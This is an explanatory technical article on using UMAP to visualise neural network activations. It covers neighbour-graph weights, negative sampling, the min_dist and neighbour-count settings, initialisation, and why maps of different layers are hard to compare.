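# UMAP Maps of Neural Network Activations, and How to Compare Them Across Layers

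## Activation matrices and how UMAP turns them into a picture

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is an algorithm that turns high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional picture by keeping neighbouring points close together. It appeared in 2018 and soon spread through bioinformatics, where researchers use it to plot large collections of single cells. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, apply it to the numbers that a network's internal units output as the network processes images or text.

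Some UMAP pictures have one point for each image or word, and others have one point for each unit. Researchers often draw a separate picture for each layer of a network and compare them, hoping to see how the network sorts its inputs from one layer to the next. The reliability of this comparison depends on the data used for each picture and on how UMAP processes that data.

### The activation matrix

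A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the rule for all the neurons of layer $l$ at once. With $f$ for the non-linear function, it reads

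$$a^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights and $b^{(l)}$ the biases. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. If the previous layer sends it 2 and 0.4, the total is 0.8 and so is the activation. If it receives 0.4 and 2 instead, the total is −1.6 and the activation is 0.

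Now feed the network $n$ inputs and write down what each of $p$ neurons puts out for each of them. The result is the activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $i$, the same convention as in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021). The inputs may be images or stretches of text; *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) defines the matrix in the same way for both. Here is a very small one, with made-up numbers:

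| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Image C | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Each row of the table is a point in $p$-dimensional space, and two rows lie close together when the network responds similarly to the two inputs, as it does here to images A and B. An embedding of the rows is an input map, in which each point is one input. Each column is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and two columns lie close together when the two neurons respond similarly across all the inputs. An embedding of the columns is a neuron map, in which each point is one neuron.

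Most people think of a layer's response to one input as the natural "vector", so the column view can be unfamiliar. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method for comparing layers, distinguishes that vector from a neuron's representation, which it defines as the neuron's set of responses over a finite dataset. Each neuron is therefore a vector with one entry per input, and its position is defined only relative to the images in that dataset.

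In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues trained small image classifiers with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. They recorded each network's activations on 9,984 test images (the full set of 10,000, minus 16 that did not fill a batch of 32). Each network had 17,280 neurons, so each matrix had 9,984 rows and 17,280 columns. They reduced the matrix both ways, treating rows as points to get a picture of the images and columns as points to get a picture of the neurons. They could also make the picture of the images for a single layer by using only that layer's columns.

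The figure of 17,280 depends on what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so a single filter yields a grid of outputs. The figure counts every grid position as a separate neuron, after pooling has shrunk the grids. This gives 12,544 neurons in the first convolutional layer, 3,136 in the second, 576 in the third and 512 in each fully connected layer, so nearly three quarters of the points in the neuron map come from the first layer. Raghu and colleagues describe this flattening, in which a layer of height $h$, width $w$ and $c$ channels becomes $h \times w \times c$ neurons, and recommend it for comparing different layers. For comparing two versions of the same layer, they prefer to treat each channel as one neuron and join its outputs from all positions, which makes each neuron's vector $h \times w$ times as long.

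### Building the neighbour graph

We can't see points in a space of 512 dimensions, let alone 17,280, so we have to map them to two dimensions, which loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and projects the points onto the first two. t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP, gives each pair of points a probability that is high when the two are close, then arranges the points on a plane so that probabilities computed from their new positions match the original ones as closely as possible.

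UMAP resembles t-SNE more than PCA. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive it from topology and Riemannian geometry. They assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, called a manifold, when distance is measured in a suitable way. They also give a purely computational account, in which UMAP builds a weighted graph of near neighbours and then draws it.

UMAP starts by measuring the distance between items. The default in umap-learn, the standard software library, is Euclidean distance, but its *UMAP API Guide* lists about two dozen others, including cosine and correlation distance. The library expects one item per row, so for a neuron map the user first transposes the activation matrix so that each neuron has its own row. The choice of distance can change which neurons count as neighbours. In the small table above, neuron 3 fires exactly twice as strongly as neuron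 1 on every image. By Euclidean distance, neuron 1 is almost equally far from neuron 3 (1.20) and neuron 2 (1.34). Cosine distance compares only the direction of vectors and ignores their size, so neuron 1 is 0 away from neuron 3 and 0.91 away from neuron 2.

UMAP then finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point $i$, where $k$ is the `n_neighbors` setting in the software. The search is approximate because comparing every pair of points would take too long on large datasets.

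Next come two numbers for each point. The offset $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour (leaving out exact duplicates, which lie at distance zero). The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets how fast the links weaken beyond that. The link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ gets the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

and UMAP searches for the $\sigma_i$ at which the weights of the $k$ links add up to a fixed total:

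$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{i \to j} = \log_2(k)$$

McInnes and colleagues chose $\log_2(k)$ on the strength of experiments, not theory.

For example, suppose $k = 3$ and a point's neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3. The offset is $\rho = 1$. The distances beyond the offset are 0, 1 and 2, so the weights are $1$, $e^{-1/\sigma}$ and $e^{-2/\sigma}$, and they must add up to $\log_2(3)$, about 1.585. If $x = e^{-1/\sigma}$, then $x + x^2$ is about 0.585, and the positive solution is about 0.414. So $\sigma$ is about 1.13, and the three weights are 1, about 0.41 and about 0.17.

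The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If the three distances had been 101, 102 and 103, the weights would have been the same. umap-learn's *How UMAP Works* explains that UMAP is designed this way because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be large and very similar to one another, so the tenth neighbour may be only slightly further away than the first. Without the offset, many points would be almost cut off from the rest.

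(The formulas count $k$ genuine neighbours. The software counts each point as its own first neighbour, as Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, point out, so the default setting of 15 links a point to 14 others.)

Since every point has its own $\rho$ and $\sigma$, two points can disagree about the link between them. Point $i$ may give $j$ a weight of 0.41 while $j$ gives $i$ a weight of 0.5, or no weight at all if $i$ is not among the nearest neighbours of $j$. UMAP merges the two weights into one:

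$$w_{ij} = w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j}\, w_{j \to i}$$

If we read each weight as the probability that its link exists, the merged weight is the probability that at least one of the two links exists. Weights of 0.41 and 0.5 combine to 0.71. Weights of 0.41 and 0 combine to 0.41, so a link that exists in only one direction is kept. The result is the neighbour graph, and UMAP doesn't use the activations themselves after this step. If two layers produce the same graph, their drawings can differ only because of random draws or a starting layout taken from outside the graph.

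### Drawing the graph

The points need somewhere to start. By default UMAP computes a starting layout from the neighbour graph by a spectral method, that is, from the eigenvectors of a matrix. If $W$ is the matrix of merged weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix holding each point's total weight, the matrix in question is the normalised Laplacian

$$L = D^{-1/2}(D - W)D^{-1/2}$$

and the eigenvectors belonging to its two smallest non-zero eigenvalues supply the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Roughly speaking, these are the coordinates that make the links as short as possible, heavy links above all, under a constraint that stops every point from landing on the same spot. The user can also ask for a random start, a start from PCA, or any list of positions. That last option becomes important when one wants to compare layers.

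After that the points move. UMAP needs a measure of closeness in the picture to hold against the weights in the graph, and for two points at distance $d$ on the plane it uses

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + a\,d^{2b}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the minimum distance, `min_dist` in the software. Ideally, similarity would stay at 1 up to that distance and then fall off exponentially, but this curve has a corner, so UMAP fits the smooth formula to it. With the default `min_dist` of 0.1, $a$ is about 1.58 and $b$ is about 0.90. Points 0.1 apart then have a similarity of about 0.97, points 1 apart about 0.39, and points 5 apart about 0.03.

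The stated aim is to make these similarities agree with the graph. UMAP measures disagreement by cross-entropy, which treats each link as an event with probability $w_{ij}$ in the graph and $v_{ij}$ in the picture. Dropping the parts that do not depend on the picture, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i<j} \Big[\, w_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log(1 - v_{ij}) \,\Big]$$

The first term falls as linked points move closer, so it attracts them, while the second falls as unlinked points move apart, so it repels them. For a single pair, the sum is lowest when $v_{ij}$ equals $w_{ij}$. The pair with a merged weight of 0.71 would settle at a distance of about 0.47 if no other points affected it.

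Differentiating the two logarithms gives the forces. Point $i$, at position $y_i$, feels from a linked point $j$ the pull

$$-\frac{2ab\,d^{2(b-1)}}{1 + a\,d^{2b}}\,(y_i - y_j)$$

and from an unlinked one the push

$$\frac{2b}{(\varepsilon + d^2)(1 + a\,d^{2b})}\,(y_i - y_j)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and only prevents division by zero. (The pull as printed in the UMAP paper lacks $a$ and $b$ in its denominator; the version here follows from the similarity formula.) At a distance of 5 a single pull is about 28 times as strong as a single push. At very short range the push is the stronger.

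With 10,000 points there are about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them unlinked. Computing every push would be slow, so UMAP computes only a random sample. In each pass over the graph, it picks each link with a probability equal to its weight and moves the two linked points closer together. It then picks a few other points at random (five by default) and pushes one of the linked points away from each. The random points stay where they are, according to *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025). The steps shrink steadily to zero over the run, which takes 200 passes for large datasets and 500 for small ones.

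This shortcut changes more than the speed. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) put forward the idea that sampling weakens the repulsion so much that UMAP does not in fact minimise its stated loss, and tested it with a version of the program that computes the full repulsion. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, the picture from that version simply flew apart. They then worked out the true strength of the repulsion. On average a point $i$ has $d_i$ of its links picked in a pass, where $d_i$ is now its total weight in the graph, and each of these brings $m$ random draws from among $n$ points. Averaged over the two members of a pair, the weight on the repulsive term is

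$$\frac{(d_i + d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

in place of $1 - w_{ij}$, which is 1 for almost every pair. (Strictly, the formula belongs to a variant that also moves the random points. Damrich and Hamprecht found that this makes no visible difference to the result.)

Some numbers show the size of the gap. The total weight of a point is typically close to $\log_2(k)$, or 3.9 at the default setting. With five random draws and the 9,984 images of Meyes and colleagues, the repulsive weight is about 0.002, some five hundred times weaker than the stated loss calls for. The balance point for a linked pair shifts accordingly, from $w_{ij}$ to

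$$\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + 0.002}$$

A link of weight 0.71 now has a target similarity of 0.997, and a link of weight 0.17 has a target of 0.99. The differences in weight set by $\rho$ and $\sigma$ therefore barely affect the target, which depends almost entirely on whether two points are linked.

Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on gene-activity data from single cells of the worm *C. elegans*. They inverted the weights, so that each point's furthest neighbour got the heaviest link and its nearest got the lightest. The picture looked much like the original, and they judged it slightly better because it was more compact. This was one dataset, but the algebra implies the same result for any large one. A UMAP picture of activations therefore mostly reflects which points are near each other, and it places linked points closer together than the activations warrant. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive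 learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022), attributes UMAP's more compact clusters, compared with those of t-SNE, to the same sampling scheme.

Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, shows that if a Gaussian curve replaced UMAP's similarity formula, the attraction would be exactly the quantity that spectral methods minimise, which is the sum of squared distances along the links, each multiplied by its weight. The optimisation would then only refine the spectral starting layout. For UMAP's actual formula, the match is an approximation that holds while linked points are very close together, and the repulsion has a different form from the one in the theorem that Yang borrows. The title overstates the match, but it is still a fair description of why the broad arrangement of a finished map so often resembles its starting layout.

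### Two layers, two pictures

Suppose a researcher has activation matrices for two layers of one network, recorded on the same images. Each row represents the same image in both matrices, but the columns do not correspond and may differ in number. UMAP processes each matrix separately, so each has its own distances, neighbour graph, starting layout and random draws.

That procedure does not link the two pictures to each other. The loss depends only on distances between points, so rotating or flipping a finished map leaves it unchanged. The starting layout can also be flipped, because an eigenvector is just as valid with all its signs reversed. McInnes and colleagues warn that the axes of a UMAP picture, unlike those of PCA, have no specific meaning. The revised text of *UMAP* (2018) adds that the optimisation is non-convex and is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, which may be one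 of many for the same graph.

If images of shoes sit at the top left in one layer's map and at the bottom right in the next, the network may not have changed how it represents them. If they form one cluster in the first map and two in the second, the network may have begun to separate boots from sandals, or the second UMAP run may have settled on a worse layout. The maps alone don't show which differences come from the network and which come from the fitting.

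## What the mathematics implies for neighbour count, minimum distance and scale

Settings explain some of the differences between two maps. The neighbour count affects the neighbour graph that UMAP builds, while the minimum distance affects only how UMAP draws that graph. Neither setting can restore what the graph leaves out, such as the size of the activations and their density.

### Neighbour count

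In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville describe the neighbour count $k$ as the scale at which the algorithm treats the data as roughly flat. A large $k$ averages out details smaller than a neighbourhood of $k$ points. Lowering $k$ keeps those details but tends to break the graph into many small pieces, so the map represents the large-scale shape less accurately.

The weights limit how small a separate group of points can be. No link weighs more than 1, and the weights of the links from each point must add up to $\log_2(k)$. At $k = 5$ the total is 2.3, so a point needs at least three links of non-negligible weight. At $k = 15$ it needs at least four, and at $k = 100$ at least seven. A group can therefore separate from the rest of the graph only if it has at least four, five or eight members respectively.

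For a group to separate, its links to the outside have to disappear. The umap-learn program deletes very weak links before it draws the graph. McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* sets the cut-off at 1/500 of the strongest weight for a run of 500 passes. Suppose ten images of a rare class lie close together, and the distances from one of them to the other nine are 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.8. At $k = 15$, these nine neighbours supply nearly all of the required total weight of 3.9. The bandwidth settles at about 0.38, and the program deletes links to anything further away than about 3.4. At $k = 100$, the required total is 6.6, the bandwidth is about three times as large, and the program keeps links out to a distance of about 8. If the nearest images of other classes lie at a distance of 5, the rare class is disconnected from the rest of the graph at $k = 15$ but has many links to it at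 $k = 100$.

An island can also come from noise. McInnes and colleagues drew points at random from the inside of a cube, which has no clusters, and found that low neighbour counts produced spurious structure. The effect weakens as the number of points grows. They also advise care with fewer than 500 points, because the approximate neighbour search and the random sampling can then give poor layouts. This matters most for neuron maps, since a narrow layer may have only a few hundred neurons.

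### Minimum distance

The minimum distance affects the map only through the constants $a$ and $b$ in the similarity formula $1/(1 + a\,d^{2b})$. The program fits them by least squares to the ideal curve, which falls off as $e^{-(d - \text{min\_dist})}$, at 300 distances between 0 and 3. Raising `min_dist` from the default of 0.1 to 0.8 changes $a$ from about 1.58 to 0.23 and $b$ from about 0.90 to 1.68. Yang lists 1.929 and 0.7915 as the default values of $a$ and $b$, but those values correspond to a `min_dist` of 0.001.

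| Distance in the map | Similarity, `min_dist` 0.1 | Similarity, `min_dist` 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

A linked pair with a target similarity of 0.99 would settle 0.06 apart under the first curve and 0.39 apart under the second, so groups of linked points spread out as `min_dist` rises. Points can sit closer together than `min_dist`, as the first pair does with a setting of 0.1. The curves cross at a distance of about 3.4, and at a distance of 10 the push between unlinked points is about a third as strong with the higher setting. Because the groups are larger and the force separating them is weaker, the empty space between them shrinks.

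umap-learn's *Basic UMAP Parameters* describes low values as giving clumpier maps, and high values as preserving the broad structure instead. The second half of that needs care. The neighbour graph is the same at every setting, so a high `min_dist` can make the broad structure easier to see but can't add information about it. McInnes and colleagues call the parameter essentially aesthetic. That is fair as a statement about information, but anyone who measures the width of a gap or the tightness of a cluster on the finished map is measuring `min_dist` as well. Maps of different layers need the same value.

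The fit also covers distances only up to 3, while a typical map is more than 10 units across. At a distance of 10, the exponential curve would give a similarity of 0.00005, but the fitted formula gives 0.010, about 200 times as much. The forces between well-separated clusters therefore depend on the formula's values at distances outside the fitted range.

### Activation size and density

Suppose a later layer responds to the images in the same pattern as an earlier one, but with activations ten times as large. Every Euclidean distance is then ten times as large, and so are the offset $\rho$ and the bandwidth $\sigma$. The weights do not change:

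$$\exp\left(-\frac{10d - 10\rho}{10\sigma}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d - \rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

The neighbours in the earlier example, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from their point, would now be at 10, 20 and 30, with the same three weights. The two layers therefore have the same neighbour graph, and separate maps don't show the tenfold growth. The starting layout doesn't show it either, because the standard version of the program stretches it to fill a square of 10 by 10 units for every dataset. To track growth, a researcher has to measure it separately, for instance as the average distance between images in each layer.

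Because each point has its own $\rho$ and $\sigma$, the factor can also differ from one region to another. If cat images lie ten times closer together than truck images, but both groups have the same internal pattern and no links to each other, UMAP gives them the same weights and draws them at about the same size. This follows from UMAP's assumption of uniform density. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work in biology which observed that dense regions spread out and sparse regions contract in real maps. A layer could therefore shrink the distances between all its cat images tenfold without changing the map. UMAP's optional densMAP mode adds a term for local density to the loss.

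Outliers have a similar problem. An image whose activations are far from those of every other image still has a nearest neighbour with a weight of 1, and the weights of its links still add up to $\log_2(k)$. UMAP pulls it towards its neighbours about as hard as it pulls any other point.

### What the weakened repulsion does to the map

The random sampling leaves UMAP's repulsion far weaker than its stated loss implies. On the worm data that Damrich and Hamprecht used, the average repulsive weight should have been 0.9999, but the actual weight never exceeded 0.0043. During the run, the loss with the weaker repulsion fell, while the stated loss was about a hundred times higher and rose for much of the time.

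Their clearest demonstration used data that was already two-dimensional. They drew 1,000 points from a flat ring, gave UMAP the original positions as the starting layout, and ran it for 10,000 passes. Although UMAP could have left the points where they were, it contracted the band of the ring almost to a line while keeping the circular shape. The result scored about 70,200 on the stated loss, worse than the score of about 63,000 for a layout in which all points are infinitely far apart. In the worm data, a group of cells that varies in two directions under PCA also shrank almost to a line. The same contraction may produce thin strands in a map of activations.

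This theory describes only the variant that moves both points of a random pair. The average force in the standard program does not correspond to any loss function.

The other condition is that the number of points $n$ must be large. This matters for neuron maps because $n$ is the number of neurons, which can vary a great deal between layers. With the default settings, a link with a weight of 0.17 has a target similarity of 0.99 in a layer of 12,544 neurons, and the pair would settle about 0.06 apart. In a layer of 512 neurons, the repulsion is 24 times as strong, the target is 0.82, and the pair would settle about 0.34 apart. The larger layer would look more tightly clustered even if its neurons were no more alike. A neighbour count of 15 also covers about 3% of the smaller layer but only about 0.1% of the larger one. Input maps avoid both problems as long as every layer's map uses the same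 images.

Damrich and colleagues find the same dependence on $n$ by a different argument. t-SNE divides each similarity in the map by the sum over all pairs, which in practice is between $50n$ and $100n$. Negative sampling, the method UMAP uses, acts like division by a fixed constant of about $n^2/2m$, where $m$ is the number of random draws per link. With five draws, that constant is 10 to 20 times the t-SNE value for 10,000 points and 70 to 140 times for 70,000. To match a larger constant, linked points have to move closer together. When Damrich and colleagues varied the constant on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, raising it made the clusters smaller and more compact until they began to merge, while lowering it made them spread out and overlap. Since the data stayed the same, how crisp the clusters look depends partly on the method.

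Draganov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2023), in *ActUp*, also trace the larger gaps in UMAP maps to this normalisation. They switched the other differences between t-SNE and UMAP on and off one by one and found that none had a significant effect. One switch set $a$ and $b$ to 1, which corresponds to a `min_dist` of about 0.2, so their result covers only a small step from the default and doesn't conflict with the large change at 0.8. Their experiments are better evidence than their supporting theorem, which assumes that the differences between pairs of map positions are independent. That cannot be true of a map with clusters.

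### Gaps between groups that share no links

If two groups of images have no links between them, the only loss terms that involve both groups are repulsive. These terms keep falling as the groups move apart, so the loss is lowest when the gap is infinite. A real run stops well short of that because the repulsion weakens with distance and the step size shrinks to zero.

A rough calculation shows where it stops. Take two compact groups of equal size with the default settings. In each pass a point feels about 20 random pushes, and about 10 of them come from the other group. At a large distance $D$, each push moves the point by about $1.13/D^{2.79}$ times the current step size. If we add this up over $T$ passes for both groups, the gap grows from $D_0$ to $D_1$, where

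$$D_1^{3.79} \approx D_0^{3.79} + 42\,T$$

After 500 passes, groups that started 5 units apart are about 14 apart, those that started 10 apart are about 15 apart, and those that started 20 apart are about 21 apart. After 200 passes, a starting gap of 10 grows to about 12.5. The program uses 500 passes for up to 10,000 points and 200 for more, so adding one image to a set of 10,000 could narrow the final gap by more than two units. The formula accounts for how differently the network responds to the two groups only to the extent that the starting gap reflects it.

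If a few links join the two groups, attraction and repulsion balance at some gap between them. For groups of 5,000 images each, that gap is about 17 when the links carry 0.5% of the graph's total weight and about 4.6 when they carry 5%. A small gap can therefore be evidence that two groups share neighbours, while a large gap only suggests that they share few or none, and its exact width is almost uninformative.

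When groups have no links between them, their arrangement depends mostly on the starting layout. The spectral method has difficulty placing them because a graph in several pieces has one zero eigenvalue for each piece, and the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues describe variation inside the pieces, not their relative positions. UMAP therefore lays out the pieces separately and uses distances in the original data to place them. This is an exception to the rule that it doesn't use the activations once it has the graph.

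### How far UMAP is spectral clustering

Huang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Decomposition Framework for Multiscale Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, explain that eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary smoothly over the graph and describe its broad organisation, while those with larger eigenvalues describe finer variation. Distinguishing ten nearly separate classes generally takes nine eigenvectors, but a two-dimensional starting layout has room for only two. Some classes can therefore overlap at the start, and the optimisation has to separate them with little guidance on where to place them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the separated clusters in a map may come partly from the optimisation pulling neighbours into compact regions, and that the global arrangement may come largely from the spectral starting layout and the early optimisation steps.

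Yang's stronger claim, that the whole of UMAP is spectral clustering, is exact only for the attraction, and only with a Gaussian similarity curve. For UMAP's own curve, the attractive loss of a link is

$$w_{ij} \log\left(1 + a\,d^{2b}\right) \approx w_{ij}\, a\, d^{2b}$$

when $d$ is small. Spectral methods need a squared distance, so Yang sets $b$ to 1. At the default `min_dist` the exponent $2b$ is 1.79, which is reasonably close to 2. At 0.8 it is 3.36, and the match is poor even for very short links. It also fails at the default setting when links are long. At a distance of 1, the exact expression is 0.95 times the weight and the approximation is 1.58 times the weight.

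Yang's account of the repulsion is a bigger problem. Yang treats UMAP's sampling as noise-contrastive estimation, a technique for fitting a probability model by telling real samples from random ones. But Damrich and colleagues show that UMAP uses negative sampling, which has a different target. Yang then argues that UMAP's repulsion plays the same role as the repulsion in the borrowed theorem, because both stop the map from collapsing to a single point. Many repulsive terms would do that, and they would give different maps. Yang's result therefore doesn't justify reading a finished map's coordinates as eigenvectors.

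### Proofs that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

A map with clear clusters suggests that the activations have clear clusters too. For t-SNE, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that this inference can fail badly. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance $A$ to its own cluster with its average distance $B$ to the nearest other cluster:

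$$S = \frac{B - A}{\max(A, B)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any chosen factor, there is another dataset whose average score is smaller by that factor but whose set of possible final t-SNE maps is exactly the same.

The proof uses the fact that t-SNE turns squared distances into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, so a constant added to every squared distance cancels out. If points lie 1 apart within clusters and 2 apart between them, the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20, which lowers the score to about 0.015 but leaves the t-SNE map unchanged.

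UMAP does not have this property exactly. It subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance before taking the exponential, which cancels a constant added to plain distances but not to squared ones. Adding a constant to squared distances still keeps their order, so every point keeps the same neighbours. Only the weights change, and not by much. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 to the squares changes the weights from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. Since UMAP's layout depends mainly on which links exist, the map should look much the same. Bergam and colleagues tried this on 2,638 blood cells and an "impostor" dataset with barely separated clusters, and UMAP drew similar clusters for both, though in different positions.

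Whether activations can behave like the impostor depends on the number of dimensions. One way to add the same constant to every squared distance is to give each point its own direction, at right angles to all the others. An exact impostor for $n$ points needs $n - 1$ dimensions, so a layer of 512 neurons can't hold one for 9,984 images. A neuron map of the same layer has only 512 points in 9,984 dimensions, which is enough. Noise can also produce an approximate impostor. If every neuron adds independent noise of variance $s^2$ to its response to every image, each squared distance between images grows by about $2ps^2$ in a layer of $p$ neurons. Two layers with very different amounts of noise, and so very different silhouette scores, can therefore give nearly the same input map. Bergam and colleagues note that this may be useful for filtering out noise, but it means a map can't show how strongly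 a layer separates its classes.

Another of their theorems covers the opposite failure, in which nearly identical data give different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets that yield them and whose squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage. The proof uses datasets whose points are all nearly the same distance apart, and the theorem concerns maps at which t-SNE could stop, which a normal run might not find. Bergam and colleagues built examples with 200 points and differences of about 1%, and UMAP was as unstable on them as t-SNE.

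They also prove that t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier. Whatever the input, the gap between one point and the rest in the final map can't be much more than about three times the width of the remaining points. They don't prove a similar limit for UMAP, although its fixed total of link weight also tends to keep outliers close.

The two methods differ more in their response to a point in the middle of the data. In high dimensions, such a point can be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. In tests with two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a single central point destroyed the clusters in the t-SNE map. UMAP reacted less strongly, probably because no link can weigh more than 1 out of a total of about 3.9, but several central points could still change the shape of its clusters. Bergam and colleagues also tested t-SNE on 2,225 news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the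 language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 central points halved the map's silhouette score, while adding 1,100 outliers did not degrade its clusters. An activation matrix may already contain central points, for example inputs to which a layer gives an average response. If one layer has such points and the next does not, the clusters can look sharper in the second map even though the distances between the other inputs have not changed.

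## Tests on data of known structure, and repeated runs

The mathematics shows which errors UMAP can make, but not how often it makes them. Researchers can check this on artificial data whose shape they chose, but not directly on activations, because nobody knows what the correct map of a layer looks like. They can also run UMAP many times on one dataset and see which parts of the map stay the same. Most of these tests use simple shapes, small images or measurements of single cells, so they show how UMAP behaves in general, not how it behaves on any particular layer.

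### Neighbour counts on a cube without clusters

In *UMAP*, McInnes and colleagues used the cube of random points to test the neighbour count and the minimum distance together. They coloured each point by using its three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue, so the colours in a map show where the points came from. They drew a grid of maps with different values of the two settings. Since the points fill the cube evenly, a faithful map would be an even patch of smoothly changing colour. The paper compares the spurious structure at low neighbour counts to the constellations people see among the stars.

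Random points never fill a space evenly. A region that should hold $k$ points typically holds about $\sqrt{k}$ more or fewer, a variation of 45% for 5 points, 26% for 15 and 7% for 200. With a neighbour count of 5, UMAP links each point only within a region that holds about 5 points, so a sparse spot can look like a border between two groups. A neighbour count of 200 averages out most of this variation.

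It also averages out real small groups, such as the ten images of a rare class in the earlier example, so the test doesn't identify one correct setting. The test is still a reason to draw each layer's map at several neighbour counts and to distrust any feature that appears only at the lowest. McInnes and colleagues judged their maps by eye, and in 2018 they left detecting spurious maps to future research.

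### Changing the starting layout

Kobak and Linderman (2021) argue in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* that the starting layout explains why some researchers have claimed UMAP preserves the broad arrangement of data better than t-SNE. Ben-Ari, Yacobi and Shaham (2025), summarising the argument in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP*, write that UMAP owes most of its global structure, and its consistency, to its spectral start. t-SNE traditionally starts from random positions. Lin and Fukuyama (2024) write in *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* that the two methods perform similarly when they start from the same layout.

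If this is right, UMAP should produce worse maps when it starts at random. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that random starts gave substantially worse maps than the spectral start, even after the optimisation had converged, and that tuning the other settings did not repair them. The maps were poor in every run, so one unlucky seed does not explain the result. The paper was introducing a rival method, PaCMAP, but tests by other groups point the same way.

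*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes maps of the same blood cells that differed only in their starting layout. With a random start, the natural killer cells (a type of immune cell) split into groups on opposite sides of a cluster of dendritic cells and monocytes. The separated groups shared many neighbours in the original data, so the gap was an artefact.

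Wang and colleagues attribute such false clusters to the short range of UMAP's forces. They argue that once a point has lost its neighbours, the attraction is too weak to bring it back. This seems overstated for a single point. By the formula for the attraction, the pull between two linked points 10 units apart still moves each by about 0.18 units at the full step size, and a run makes 200 or 500 passes. A more likely cause is that other clusters block the way. Points repel each other strongly at short range, so a group that has to cross another cluster to reach its neighbours can get stuck, and the killer cells did have a cluster between them.

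A random start does even more damage to continuous shapes. Draganov and colleagues tested the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral in three dimensions, which a good map should unroll. Neither UMAP nor t-SNE unrolled it from a random start, with or without the normalisation that distinguishes the two methods. A version of t-SNE without normalisation kept the sheet intact when it began from the spectral layout. That layout follows the neighbour graph, which runs along the sheet and not across the gaps between its turns, so most of the unrolling happens before the optimisation begins.

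In the same experiments, changing the initialization did much less harm to maps of data with distinct classes. On the MNIST digits, it moved the clusters around but hardly changed how well a point's neighbours in the map predicted its class. On three other image sets, this accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points, averaged over four methods. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the clusters are arranged correctly.

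The size of the starting layout also matters. Wang and colleagues tested this with a curve that was already two-dimensional, so the correct map was the data itself. The methods' forces could pull the curve apart even when the methods started from this correct map. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the starting positions by 1,000, every method returned a perfect curve, but only because it had barely moved the points. A link 1,000 units long moves its points by less than 0.002 units per step. The fixed 10-by-10 starting square in umap-learn limits the risk that the points stay close to where they started.

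PCA is a common alternative to the spectral start, but the choice between them can change the map. When Ben-Ari and colleagues compared the two on simple curved shapes, UMAP kept the shapes whole from the spectral start but split some of them into separate pieces from the PCA start. A PCA projection can put distant parts of a curved shape on top of each other before the optimisation starts. Ben-Ari and colleagues chose shapes that should suit a spectral method, so the comparison doesn't show that PCA is the worse choice for activations.

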